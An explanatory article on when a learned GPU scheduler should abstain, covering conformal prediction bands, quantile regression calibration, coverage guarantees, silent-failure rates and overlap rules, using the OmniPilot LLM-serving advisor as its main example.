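# When a learned scheduler should abstain: conformal prediction bands and feature-range checks

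## What a learned scheduler is and what it means for it to abstain

A learned scheduler is software that uses records of past runs to predict how a computing job will perform under each available way of running it, and then recommends one. With an ordinary cluster scheduler such as Slurm, the user specifies the hardware and the scheduler matches the request to whatever is free. A learned scheduler spares the user from guessing which hardware to choose, but a bad prediction can result in the job running on unsuitable hardware. This risk is greatest for jobs unlike any in the records.

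As a safeguard, the scheduler can abstain, which means it makes no recommendation when a check casts doubt on its prediction. One such check can use a conformal band, a prediction interval whose width comes from the model's errors on held-out past runs. Another can test whether the input lies in the feature box, where every feature is within the range of the data used to fit the model.

### From a request to a recommendation

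*OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) describes a system of this kind for serving large language models on Harvard's shared Kempner AI cluster. OmniPilot is an advisor that predicts performance and recommends a configuration before the job goes to Slurm. The paper is a preprint, and all its results come from that cluster.

Anyone serving a language model on this cluster must first choose a GPU type, the number of GPUs to split the model across (the tensor-parallel degree) and a numerical precision for the weights. Of 561 benchmark runs, 80 (14%) failed at launch because the hardware didn't support the chosen format or memory ran out. Simple rules of thumb don't prevent every bad choice. With this cluster's software, one 4-bit format, AWQ, ran slower than 16-bit weights, and another, GPTQ, did not run at all with the model Gemma-2-27b. On an A100 GPU, Qwen2.5-32B in 16-bit precision filled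 its key-value cache, the memory that holds intermediate results for text already processed, and users waited about 16 seconds for the first output. Mistral-Small-24B used only 53% of its cache under the same conditions.

A request to OmniPilot specifies the language model, the expected concurrency (how many requests the server handles at once), the context length (how much text the model must take in) and, optionally, a service target such as a maximum delay. The advisor adds the current state of the cluster. Each candidate configuration combines a GPU type, a GPU count (one, two, four or eight) and one of four numerical precisions. The three GPU types in the main evaluation give 48 combinations, though not all of them fit in memory.

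For each feasible configuration, the advisor predicts eight quantities. It uses six to make its recommendation: tokens per second over all users (a token is a word or part of one), requests per second, the delay before the first token, start-up time, peak use of the key-value cache and average power. The other two measure how busy the GPU's circuits are. Balamurugan and Bush leave these out of the ranking because the cluster's monitoring samples them only once a minute, which is too infrequent for useful predictions.

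The predictions then go into a single score, the utility:

*utility = value of the tokens served − compute cost − queueing cost − expected cost of a failed launch − cost of missing the service target − penalty for a nearly full cache*

The value of the tokens is predicted throughput times runtime times a price per token. Balamurugan and Bush set that price at 2 × 10⁻⁷ because it reproduces the choices of an expert operator, who would put a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 and a 32-billion-parameter model on two. The ranking therefore reflects that operator's preference for cheap hardware. The failure term uses the cluster's job history, where launches succeeded 72% of the time on one H100 and 38% of the time on four. Those rates combine many kinds of jobs, so the advisor adjusts each one towards the overall average before using it.

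How good is the resulting choice? The natural measure is regret, the utility lost by taking the recommended configuration instead of the best one:

$$\text{regret} = U(\text{best configuration}) - U(\text{recommended configuration})$$

Regret can be computed only when several configurations have been run for the same work. The benchmark data met this condition for 65 workload cells, which are groups of runs that share a model, context length, concurrency and prompt length. OmniPilot picked the best configuration in 95% of them, with a mean regret of 0.003. On a slightly larger dataset it picked the best in 92% of cells, with a regret of 0.006. A policy of always maximising throughput on the newest GPU had a regret of 4.73, but a simpler rule, "take the cheapest configuration that fits", picked the best in 91% of cells, with a regret of 0.010. An operator who fell back on the cheapest-fit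 rule when the scheduler abstained would therefore lose very little on familiar workloads.

Regret can be zero even when the predictions are wrong. If every throughput prediction is 40% too high, the order of the configurations may still be right. Errors that affect only one configuration are more dangerous. Before the utility included the cache penalty, the advisor chose the wrong precision for Qwen2.5-32B on the A100, and that cell alone had a regret of 0.28.

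### Why the model always returns a number

OmniPilot predicts with gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether the concurrency exceeds 500, and each path ends in a leaf that stores a number. The model combines the numbers from all its trees, a structure that *Mixed-Integer Convex Nonlinear Optimization with Gradient-Boosted Trees Embedded* (2018) sets out formally. Every possible input reaches a leaf in every tree, so the model always returns a number and has no way to answer "unknown".

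Suppose the fitting data stop at a concurrency of 1,000 and a request arrives for 5,000. Every threshold test on concurrency gives the same result for 5,000 as for 1,000, so the request lands in the same leaves and, other things equal, receives the same prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) calls this flat extrapolation. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes it as returning the value of the nearest group of samples.

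A model can fail badly on inputs outside its training range. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports a boosted-tree model that did well on some targets but failed on two others. The test data included an unusually bad day on the network, when one feature reached 15.3 against a maximum of 7.5 in training. The model's R² on those two targets was −12.46 and −113.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The paper recommends neural networks where extreme events are likely, because they generalise more gracefully. They may score better, but they will also produce an output for any input, just as a fitted straight line continues past its last data point.

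This is because these models learn how the output depends on the input, but not which inputs are common. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, explains that as a result, such a model can often flag an ambiguous case but cannot detect a new one by itself.

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the distribution of the training data from the distribution the system meets in use. A request can be new in the sense of being out-of-distribution, which means it is drawn from a different distribution than the fitting and calibration data. Such a request can still lie inside the feature box, because none of its features has to be extreme.

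### A predictor with a gate

The standard remedy adds a separate function that decides whether to use the prediction. *SelectiveNet* (2019) credits the formulation to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010, though work on the idea goes back at least to 1970. A selective predictor is a pair: a prediction function $f$ and an accept-or-abstain function $g$. For an input $x$,

$$(f,g)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1 \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } g(x)=0 \end{cases}$$

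In practice $g$ usually compares a score with a threshold. The score may come from the prediction, as the width of a conformal band does, or from the input alone, as with a feature box. In the first case, the model has to run before the gate can be applied. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that an input-only gate works with any predictor and makes the reason for a refusal easy to see, but can't use information from the predictor about when its output may be unreliable. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) presents an input-only gate that learns which recent patterns tend to precede large forecasting errors, so this kind of gate can do more than detect novel inputs.

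### Refusing, labelling and handing over

The formula leaves open what happens after $g(x)=0$, and systems that all claim to abstain do quite different things at that point.

The simplest way for a scheduler to abstain is to give the operator no recommendation. A milder way is to give the recommendation with a low-confidence label. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, keeps rejected predictions as lower-confidence candidates that an expert, for example, can examine. A label helps only if somebody acts on it. OmniPilot's operators may include AI agents that submit jobs for people, and an agent that reads the top recommendation but skips the label will launch the job anyway.

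A system can also hand the decision to a fallback, which may be a fixed rule, a trial measurement or a person. Rotman and colleagues did this for video streaming. The learned controller Pensieve chose the video quality until a novelty detector flagged three time steps in a row, and then a simple rule based on the playback buffer took over. Pensieve beat this rule when network conditions resembled its training data but typically did worse when they didn't, so switching could improve performance. The scheduler in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) reverts to a certified reference schedule whenever its own proposal fails a safety test. It rarely has to revert, because missed hard deadlines were heavily penalized during training.

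Handing over also has drawbacks. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of algorithms that use predictions, gives the example of memory caches. Two caching methods will have stored different pages, so switching between them can itself cause misses. On a cluster, a trial measurement takes up GPU time that other users want.

Balamurugan and Bush are inconsistent about which of these responses OmniPilot uses. In their method section, a request outside the measured ranges keeps its prediction, but its confidence is downgraded to "low". A diagram of the same system shows such a request bypassing prediction altogether, and the architecture section mentions a rule-based fallback that takes over after an abstention. Their evaluation reports predictions and errors for requests in the "low" group, so it tests the label but not the fallback. The paper therefore gives no evidence on whether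 operators get better configurations after an abstention than they would by following the doubtful recommendation.

### Two rates with one name

The word "coverage" has two unrelated senses in writing on abstention and prediction intervals. It can mean the acceptance rate, which is the share of requests the advisor answers, $P(g(X)=1)$; the abstention rate is one minus this. It can also mean interval coverage, which is the share of true outcomes that fall inside their bands, $P(L(X) \le Y \le U(X))$, where $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper ends of the band and $Y$ is the true outcome. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, warn of this clash and always qualify the word. Inácio and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the acceptance rate, while the column headed "80% coverage" in the OmniPilot paper gives interval coverage.

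How often an advisor answers doesn't determine how often its bands are right. It could answer every request and get most of the bands wrong, or answer one request in ten and get nearly all of them right.

Abstaining also changes the interval coverage that users see, which is the share of answered requests whose band contains the true outcome. Suppose that 80 of 100 bands contain the true outcome, and the advisor abstains on 20 requests whose bands were all correct. Only 60 of the 80 requests it answers have a correct band, so coverage falls from the advertised 80% to 75%. Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019), in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, therefore estimate coverage among accepted cases only.

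### Counting silent failures

A silent failure is a request that the advisor answers without a warning but with an error larger than a stated tolerance. A tolerance is needed because predicted throughput is almost never exactly right. Twenty per cent might be reasonable for an operator choosing between GPUs, but someone has to choose the figure, and every rate below depends on it.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, separate two rates that are easy to confuse. They write about classifiers, but the definitions carry over once there is a tolerance. Let $e$ be the error and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. Then

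$$\text{silent failures per request} = P(e > \varepsilon \text{ and } g = 1)$$

$$\text{silent failures per answered request} = P(e > \varepsilon \mid g = 1)$$

The rate per request is the rate per answered request multiplied by the acceptance rate. A user who receives a recommendation wants to know the rate per answered request, which is the chance that the recommendation is bad. The person who runs the cluster cares how many bad recommendations users receive in a month of traffic, so the rate per request is more useful to them.

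Some invented counts for 1,000 requests illustrate the difference. In the bottom row, "accurate" means that the prediction would have been within tolerance if the advisor had given it.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 840 | 60 (silent failures) | 900 |
| Abstained | 70 (needless abstentions) | 30 (caught errors) | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rate is 90%. Silent failures are 6.0% of all requests and 6.7% of answered requests. The gate does better than chance, since 30% of the requests it stopped had inaccurate predictions, compared with 9% of all requests. It still missed two thirds of the inaccurate predictions.

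Now suppose that the operator adopts a much stricter gate, which answers 540 requests, 40 of them inaccurately. Silent failures fall to 4.0% of all requests but rise to 7.4% of answered requests, because the stricter gate has rejected mostly accurate predictions. An advisor that never answers would have a per-request rate of zero. A silent-failure rate is therefore nearly meaningless without its denominator and the acceptance rate.

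A better gate is only one way to reduce the silent failures in the upper right cell. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) divides preventing silent failures into two tasks, avoiding errors and detecting those that remain. An advisor with more accurate predictions may therefore have fewer silent failures than one with a better gate.

On a working cluster, the bottom row of the table is mostly blank. When the advisor abstains and the fallback chooses a different configuration, the one the advisor would have recommended isn't run, so nobody learns whether the advisor's prediction was good. Filling in that row requires deliberate benchmark runs on requests the gate rejected.

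## How a conformal band is computed and what it guarantees

A conformal band gets its width from the model's errors on held-out runs. Errors on the runs used for fitting tend to be too small because the model has been adjusted to those runs. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) warn in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* that intervals built from fitting errors can contain the true outcome much less often than intended, a problem that conformal prediction avoids.

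### From held-out errors to a band

The original method refits the model for every candidate outcome of every new case, which is slow. A cheaper version, split conformal prediction, fits the model once and sets some of the data aside:

1. Divide the past runs at random into a fitting set and a calibration set of $n$ runs.
2. Fit the model $f$ on the fitting set alone.
3. Give each calibration run a score, the size of the model's error on it: $R_i = |y_i - f(x_i)|$.
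4. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, such as 0.2 for an 80% band. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $q$.
5. For a new request $x$, report the band from $f(x) - q$ to $f(x) + q$.

If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no such score and the band is infinitely wide. A finite 80% band therefore needs at least four calibration runs, a 95% band at least 19, and a 99% band at least 99.

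### The rank argument

The band contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Barber's tutorial slides, *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*, describe the same condition as every ordering being equally likely, given the unordered set of cases. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so is a random sample from a fixed list of runs. A time series in which each value depends on earlier ones is not, even if its overall behaviour never changes. Job logs from a busy cluster may well be such a series.

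The proof is short. The model saw neither the calibration runs nor the new one during fitting, so it treats all $n+1$ of them alike, and their scores are exchangeable too. Suppose for now that no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest of the $n+1$. The chance that it ranks among the $k$ smallest is $k/(n+1)$. It does so exactly when it is no larger than $q$, the $k$-th smallest calibration score, and that is the same as the outcome lying inside the band. Hence

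$$P(\text{outcome in band}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

The inequality holds because $k$ is at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, and ties can only raise the coverage probability. Without ties, rounding up to get $k$ adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to that probability, so the band's coverage isn't much higher than required.

The proof also explains the $n+1$ in the formula for $k$, which counts the new run along with the $n$ calibration runs. With 20 calibration scores and an 80% band, the formula selects the 17th smallest score, which gives 17/21, or 81%. The 16th smallest would give only 16/21, or 76%, even though 16 is 80% of 20.

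The coverage guarantee does not require the model to be accurate. A poor model has large errors on the calibration runs, so it gets a wide band that contains the outcome as often as a good model's narrow one. Therefore, 80% interval coverage is not evidence that an advisor predicts well, and an operator also has to look at the band's width.

### Letting the width vary

The band above has the same width for every request, which suits a scheduler badly. An error of 500 tokens per second matters little for a configuration that produces 30,000, but it is half the throughput of one that produces 1,000. Some workloads are also harder to predict than others.

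*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) uses a model to predict a band for each input, then corrects the band using errors on held-out data. The initial band comes from quantile regression, which estimates the value that the outcome falls below with a given probability. For the 0.9 quantile, the fitting procedure penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. This pushes the prediction up until about 90% of outcomes lie below it. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles form a raw 80% band, $[q_{lo}(x), q_{hi}(x)]$.

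The raw band carries no guarantee for a limited amount of data, and Romano and colleagues found that neural networks could produce bands that were much too narrow. They therefore score each calibration run by where its outcome $y$ fell relative to its raw band:

$$E = \max\{\,q_{lo}(x) - y,\; y - q_{hi}(x)\,\}$$

An outcome outside the raw band has a positive score equal to its distance from the nearer end, and an outcome inside has the negative of that distance. As before, the $k$-th smallest score is the offset $Q$, and the reported band runs from $q_{lo}(x) - Q$ to $q_{hi}(x) + Q$. If the raw bands were too wide, $Q$ is negative and the correction narrows them. The rank argument still applies because it works for any score computed from the fitted model in the same way for every run.

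In a simulation where the noise varied with the input, Romano and colleagues built 90% bands by both methods. The fixed-width bands were 2.91 units wide and contained 91.4% of outcomes. The corrected quantile bands averaged 1.99 units wide and contained 91.1%.

Balamurugan and Bush use this method in OmniPilot, but they fit the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles to the logarithm of each quantity, because throughput and delay span orders of magnitude and the model's errors tend to be proportional to the value being predicted. Subtracting an offset from a logarithm divides the original value by a fixed factor, and adding the offset multiplies it by that factor, so a single offset widens every band by the same factor at each end.

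Suppose that the raw band for a configuration is 900 to 1,400 tokens per second. Three calibration runs that happened to have this raw band would score as follows, in natural logarithms:

| Measured throughput | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 850 | below the band | ln(900/850) = 0.06 |
| 1,100 | inside the band | ln(900/1,100) = −0.20 |
| 1,500 | above the band | ln(1,500/1,400) = 0.07 |

Suppose there are 19 calibration scores and the target is 80%. Then $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.8 \rceil = 16$, and the offset is the 16th smallest score. If that score is 0.10, the lower end of the band becomes $900 \times e^{-0.10} \approx 814$ tokens per second and the upper end becomes $1{,}400 \times e^{0.10} \approx 1{,}547$. For a faster configuration with a raw band of 9,000 to 14,000, the same offset gives about 8,144 to 15,472.

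Quantiles that are fitted separately can come out in the wrong order, for example with the 0.1 quantile above the median. This happened in 9.7% of OmniPilot's raw throughput predictions and 10.1% of its raw cache usage predictions, so the system sorts the quantiles before reporting them. The guarantee still holds as long as the calibration scores are also computed from the sorted bands.

The method also doesn't control which end of the band the misses fall on. The 20% of runs allowed to miss could all be slower than the lower end, which is the side that matters to someone with a service target. Romano and colleagues give a variant that calibrates each end separately, so an operator could allow 10% of runs to miss on each side. They note that this variant offers a stronger guarantee.

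### An average over requests

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all the requests that might arrive. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, if nine in ten of a scheduler's requests are for small models and the rest are for large ones, its bands could be right 88% of the time for small models and only 8% of the time for large ones, and interval coverage would still be 80% overall.

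Operators would prefer a conditional guarantee, one that holds for each input. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that no useful method can offer this without assumptions about the data. If a method guarantees 80% coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution, then its prediction set must be infinitely long at least 80% of the time at almost any input that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

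A finite set of past runs can't show how throughput behaves for every possible request. Throughput might be normal everywhere except in a tiny region around the new request. The past runs would almost certainly include none from that region, so they would look the same whether or not it existed. A method that has to be right in both cases must allow for any outcome.

The result doesn't apply to inputs that recur exactly, because a method can calibrate only on past runs with the same input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends this exception to any setting with a finite list of possible inputs. A scheduler could calibrate this way for a few workloads that people run repeatedly, but not for a request with a new combination of context length and concurrency.

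Barber and colleagues show that a method guaranteeing even 80% interval coverage within every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of requests can do essentially no better than an ordinary band with a 98% target, because all the misses could fall within one tenth of requests. Guarantees for a few groups chosen in advance are much easier to provide. Vovk's version computes a separate offset for each category, so an operator could have one for A100s and another for H100s, each based on fewer calibration runs. Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, analyses a related approach that sets the offset by regression on features of the input, such as group membership. Coverage comes close to the target in each group if the group is common enough and there are enough calibration data.

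The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. If the runs in that set happen to be unusually easy, the offset will be too small for as long as the advisor uses it. Vovk gives a formula for this risk, assuming independent runs. With 19 calibration scores and an 80% target, as in the example above, there is about a 13% chance that the band's true interval coverage is below 70%. With 100 scores, the chance is under 1%.

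The guarantee also may not hold when the advisor chooses among configurations, because the rank argument only covers a configuration chosen without regard to its prediction. Picking the configuration with the best prediction favours those whose throughput the advisor happens to have overestimated. The recommended configuration is then not typical of the calibration runs, and its throughput may fall below the band more often than the target suggests.

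### Which runs to calibrate on

All of this assumes that the calibration runs resemble future requests. OmniPilot's benchmark data show that this assumption can easily fail, even when every run uses the same cluster and software.

Runs within the same workload cell have a lot in common. If a developer assigns individual runs to calibration at random, many of them will closely resemble runs in the fitting data. The model predicts these runs well, so their scores and the offset are small. A request from a new cell has no such similar runs in the fitting data. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) study the general problem in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. They point out that ordinary exchangeability may fail for grouped or repeated measurements, and replace it with a hierarchical form that accounts for the groups.

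Balamurugan and Bush compared an offset from randomly chosen runs with one from whole cells that they had held out of fitting. The target was 80%, and they measured interval coverage on cells the model had not seen:

| Predicted quantity | Random-run offset | Held-out-cell offset | Increase in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 64% | 80% | 12% |
| Delay before first token | 69% | 80% | 8% |
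| Peak cache usage | 69% | 81% | 4% |

The shortfall with random runs is a real finding, but the recovery to 80–81% holds by construction. Balamurugan and Bush state in an appendix that they chose the offset so that 80% of these same held-out errors would fit inside the bands.

They therefore ran a nested check, using different cells to set the offset and to test it. Coverage with the random-run offset again fell short, at 66% for throughput, 73% for the delay and 67% for cache usage. The held-out-cell offset reached 80–84% coverage, but it made the bands 1.34 to 1.51 times as wide as before, a much larger increase than the 4–12% in the table. With only 56 to 98 cells, these estimates are uncertain, but they are still the best evidence that OmniPilot's bands work on new cells of a familiar kind.

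The rank argument does not cover OmniPilot's band, because it requires one fixed model and OmniPilot's offset pools errors from several models, each fitted with different cells left out. The closest textbook method is the jackknife, which leaves out one run at a time. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) notes that no general guarantee is known for the jackknife with limited data. A modified method, introduced in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019), guarantees only $1-2\alpha$ coverage, which is 60% for a band with an 80% target.

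A chemistry experiment isolates the effect of the calibration data more cleanly. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) used gradient-boosted trees and the same quantile method as OmniPilot to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fats. They tested the model on molecules whose core structure, or scaffold, was absent from the fitting data. In each of 18 repetitions, they kept the fitted model and the 832 test molecules the same and changed only the calibration set. One set contained 441 molecules with scaffolds from the training pool, and the other contained 428 with new scaffolds.

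With a target of 0.90, interval coverage was 0.841 after calibration on familiar scaffolds and 0.904 after calibration on new ones. Calibrating on new scaffolds also made the intervals about 15% wider on average (3.08 versus 2.67). The coverage gap persisted at other targets. At 0.80, for example, coverage was 0.736 with familiar scaffolds and 0.804 with new ones. Only the calibration set differed, so it must account for the shortfall in coverage.

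A mismatch between calibration and test data doesn't always push coverage below the target. On a second dataset, where the task was to predict whether molecules enter the brain, Srivastava and Kassetty's prediction sets contained the right label more than 90% of the time with either calibration set. Part of the excess came from a rule in their code that prevented empty sets, but calibration on familiar scaffolds gave 94.5% coverage even without that rule. Without exchangeability, interval coverage may be above or below the target, and the calibration scores alone can't show which.

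Both studies remedied this by calibrating on cases as unfamiliar as the ones to come. For an advisor that will face new combinations of context length and concurrency, calibration requires holding out whole combinations, or whole model families if those will be new. Srivastava and Kassetty call their better calibration set an oracle because it requires measured outcomes for the new kind of molecule. Similarly, a cluster operator would have to benchmark unfamiliar workloads before trusting the advisor's bands for them, and do so again as the workloads change.

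## Abstaining when the band is wide or the options overlap

An advisor can use its conformal bands in two ways to decide when to abstain. Under the width rule, it abstains when a band is wider than some limit. Under the overlap rule, it abstains when the bands don't settle the decision, because the two best configurations' bands overlap or one band straddles a threshold such as a service target. The rules often give different results, since a wide band can lie entirely above the target and a narrow one can straddle it.

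### The width rule

A band can meet its coverage guarantee and still be too wide to inform a decision. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) argues that, for engineering models, the guarantee is then of limited use and the system needs a reliable way to abstain.

The limit on width can come from the error tolerance. If an operator tolerates throughput up to 20% above or below the prediction, the advisor answers only when both ends of the band are within 20% of the prediction. If it predicts 1,150 tokens per second with a band from 814 to 1,547, it abstains, because the ends are 29% below and 35% above. When it answers, throughput can exceed the tolerance only by falling outside the band, so every silent failure is an outcome outside the band. With valid 80% bands, silent failures are therefore at most 20% of all requests,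 though their share of answered requests may be higher.

An operator can also start from an acceptance rate, such as 80%, and have the advisor abstain on the 20% of requests with the widest bands. In theory, the best policy at any acceptance rate is to abstain where the expected loss is highest. If an advisor answers a request with an expected loss of 0.3 and abstains on one with an expected loss of 0.1, swapping the two lowers the average loss on answered requests without changing the acceptance rate. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time series Forecasting* (Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for forecasts that span several time steps. With squared error, the expected loss of a well-fitted model is the variance of the outcome for that input. Band width is a rough proxy for this variance and is only as accurate as the model's estimate of it.

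### The overlap rule

The threshold version of the overlap rule is easiest to analyse. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Skill Add Value?*, study when to give an AI agent a "skill", a reusable procedure for a kind of task. They predict how much the skill would raise the agent's chance of success and put an error band around that prediction. Their three-way gate works as follows:

- If the whole band is above the threshold, use the skill.
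- If the whole band is at or below the threshold, don't use it.
- If the band straddles the threshold, abstain.

If the band is valid, meaning that it contains the true value, the gate is right whenever it doesn't abstain. An abstention is informative too. It means that the threshold lies inside the band, and a valid band also contains the true value. Two points inside a band of half-width $B$ can be no further apart than its full width, so

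$$|\text{true value} - \text{threshold}| \le 2B$$

Suppose the service target is 1,000 tokens per second and the advisor predicts 1,100 with a half-width of 150. The band from 950 to 1,250 includes the target, so the advisor abstains. If the band also contains the true throughput, that throughput is within 250 of the target. In general, the difference is at most twice the half-width, which is 300 here. When bands are narrow, the advisor therefore abstains only on close calls, where a wrong decision would do little harm. The bound still holds for wide bands, but it is too loose to be of much use.

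Xu and colleagues' own error band has this problem. They predict the gain from six similar past tasks, and with one pair of runs per task, the half-width of a 95% band is at least 1.109. Because the gain must lie between −1 and 1, the band would always include a threshold of zero and the gate would always abstain. With three pairs of runs per task, the minimum half-width falls to 0.640. Their main experiments use a simpler policy that applies the skill whenever the predicted gain is positive, so they don't test the gate.

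The other version of the rule compares two configurations. If their bands are both valid and don't overlap, the configuration with the higher band is truly better. If they overlap, the order is in doubt, but the possible loss may still be small. Let $L_1$ be the lower end of the top-ranked configuration's band and $U_2$ the upper end of the runner-up's. If both bands are valid, the runner-up can beat the top-ranked configuration by at most $U_2 - L_1$. For bands of 1,100 to 1,500 and 1,000 to 1,150 tokens per second, this is 50 tokens per second, which would hardly justify abstaining. Operators could therefore have the advisor abstain only when $U_2 - L_1$ exceeds the loss they are willing to accept. This rule would suit a system like OmniPilot, where Balamurugan and Bush found that the remaining wrong choices were mostly near-ties between H100 and H200 GPUs, with little regret.

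Overlapping bands can also overstate the uncertainty about which configuration is faster. If the advisor overestimates every configuration's throughput by the same factor, each band has to be wide, even though the ranking is correct. A band for the ratio of two configurations' throughputs would cancel the shared error, but calibrating it requires past workloads that ran on both.

An advisor may, like OmniPilot, calibrate a band for each predicted quantity but rank configurations by utility, which combines several of them. Non-overlapping throughput bands then don't prove that one configuration has the higher utility. The overlap rule needs a band for utility itself, which the operator can calibrate from past errors in predicted utility.

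### Choosing among many configurations

An 80% band holds for 80% of requests when the advisor considers one configuration. With several, the chance that all the bands hold at once is lower. If each of $K$ bands misses with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\text{at least one band misses}) \le K\alpha$$

Two 80% bands are guaranteed to hold together only at least 60% of the time. The standard correction gives each of $K$ bands a miss rate of $\alpha/K$, so the chance that any of them misses is at most $\alpha$. For two bands to hold together 80% of the time, each therefore needs a level of 90%.

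The overlap rule compares only two bands, but $K$ must count every candidate because the advisor uses all the predictions to choose those two. For the 48 combinations in OmniPilot's main evaluation, each band would need a level of about 99.6%. A finite band at that level requires at least 239 calibration runs, compared with four for a single 80% band. The bands would also be much wider, so more of them would overlap and the advisor would abstain more often.

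The correction allows for the worst case, in which no two bands miss on the same workload, but in practice one model's errors often coincide. If an operator has benchmarked every configuration on each calibration workload, each workload's score can be its largest error across configurations. The usual rank argument then gives an offset for bands that jointly cover all the configurations of a new workload, and the bands widen only as much as the errors require.

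The advisor's tendency to pick configurations it has overestimated is a separate problem, and its effect can be large. Suppose ten configurations are equally good, their errors are independent, and each has an 80% band of the same width that misses 10% of the time on each side. The advisor picks the one it overestimates most. The outcome falls below that configuration's band whenever at least one of the ten overestimates is large enough, which has a probability of

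$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Actual throughput falls below the band 10% of the time for a configuration picked at random, but 65% of the time for the recommended one. This example is extreme, and the problem shrinks when one configuration is clearly best or when the errors are shared. The harm here comes from the promised throughput, which someone may have relied on to meet a service target, rather than from the choice, since all ten configurations are equally good. The $\alpha/K$ correction also fixes this problem by widening each band to a 98% band, which reduces the chance that the recommended configuration falls below its band to about 10%.

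Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, calibrate directly for the chosen option. They use one part of the data to set the system's rule for choosing, then calibrate on separate cases where the logged action was the one the system would have chosen. They weight these cases because the logging process took some actions more often than others. In simulations with three possible actions, their method kept interval coverage at the target, while a method that ignored the effect of the action fell slightly below it. In data from a marketing trial with 64,000 customers, their method stayed close to the target, while the other method was above it and so more cautious than necessary. A scheduler with benchmarks of every configuration can do the equivalent by scoring only the configuration that the advisor would have recommended for each held-out workload.

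### What the conformal correction doesn't change

The width rule is often described as conformal abstention, but the conformal step may have no effect on which requests the advisor rejects. Conformalized quantile regression moves both ends of the raw band by the same offset $Q$, so for any two requests $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\text{width}(x) = [q_{hi}(x) + Q] - [q_{lo}(x) - Q] = \text{raw width}(x) + 2Q$$

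$$\text{width}(x_1) - \text{width}(x_2) = \text{raw width}(x_1) - \text{raw width}(x_2)$$

The widest fifth of the bands therefore belongs to the same cases before and after calibration. Srivastava and Kassetty confirmed this in their molecular study, where the calibrated and uncalibrated versions rejected the same molecules in every repetition. With the simplest conformal band, the width rule can't distinguish between requests because every request gets the same width.

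Calibration matters if the limit is a fixed width, because a larger offset pushes more bands over it. It can also change how bands rank by width if the operator measures width on a different scale from the one used for calibration. OmniPilot applies its offset on a log scale, so bands keep their order by the ratio of upper to lower end but may change order by width in tokens per second. For example, raw bands of 900 to 1,400 and 5,000 to 5,490 tokens per second have widths of 500 and 490. An offset of 0.10 turns them into about 814 to 1,547 and 4,524 to 6,067, which makes the second band about twice as wide as the first. The first band has the larger ratio both before and after.

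An offset that varies with the input can change the ranking on any scale. Separate offsets for A100s and H100s would do so, as would some methods that weight calibration cases by their similarity to the new request.

### Large errors and interval misses

Since the ranking comes from the model, the width rule works only if the model's raw bands are wider where its predictions are less accurate. Rubi and Katz tested this on 18 tabular datasets. Their method, SelPI, trains a neural network to produce an interval, a point estimate inside it and a decision on whether to answer. The network learns the intervals directly, with a target of 95% coverage, so they are not conformal bands and have no coverage guarantee.

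They used AUROC to measure how well interval width identifies two kinds of failure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a wider interval than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The median AUROC was 0.72 for large point errors, which they defined as above-median errors among cases whose interval contained the outcome. It was 0.38 for interval misses, so intervals that missed the outcome tended to be narrower than those that contained it.

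Part of the 0.72 follows from the design. When an interval contains both the point estimate and the outcome, the error can't exceed the interval's width, so a narrow interval rules out a large error. The same holds for a conformal quantile band that contains both the median prediction and the outcome.

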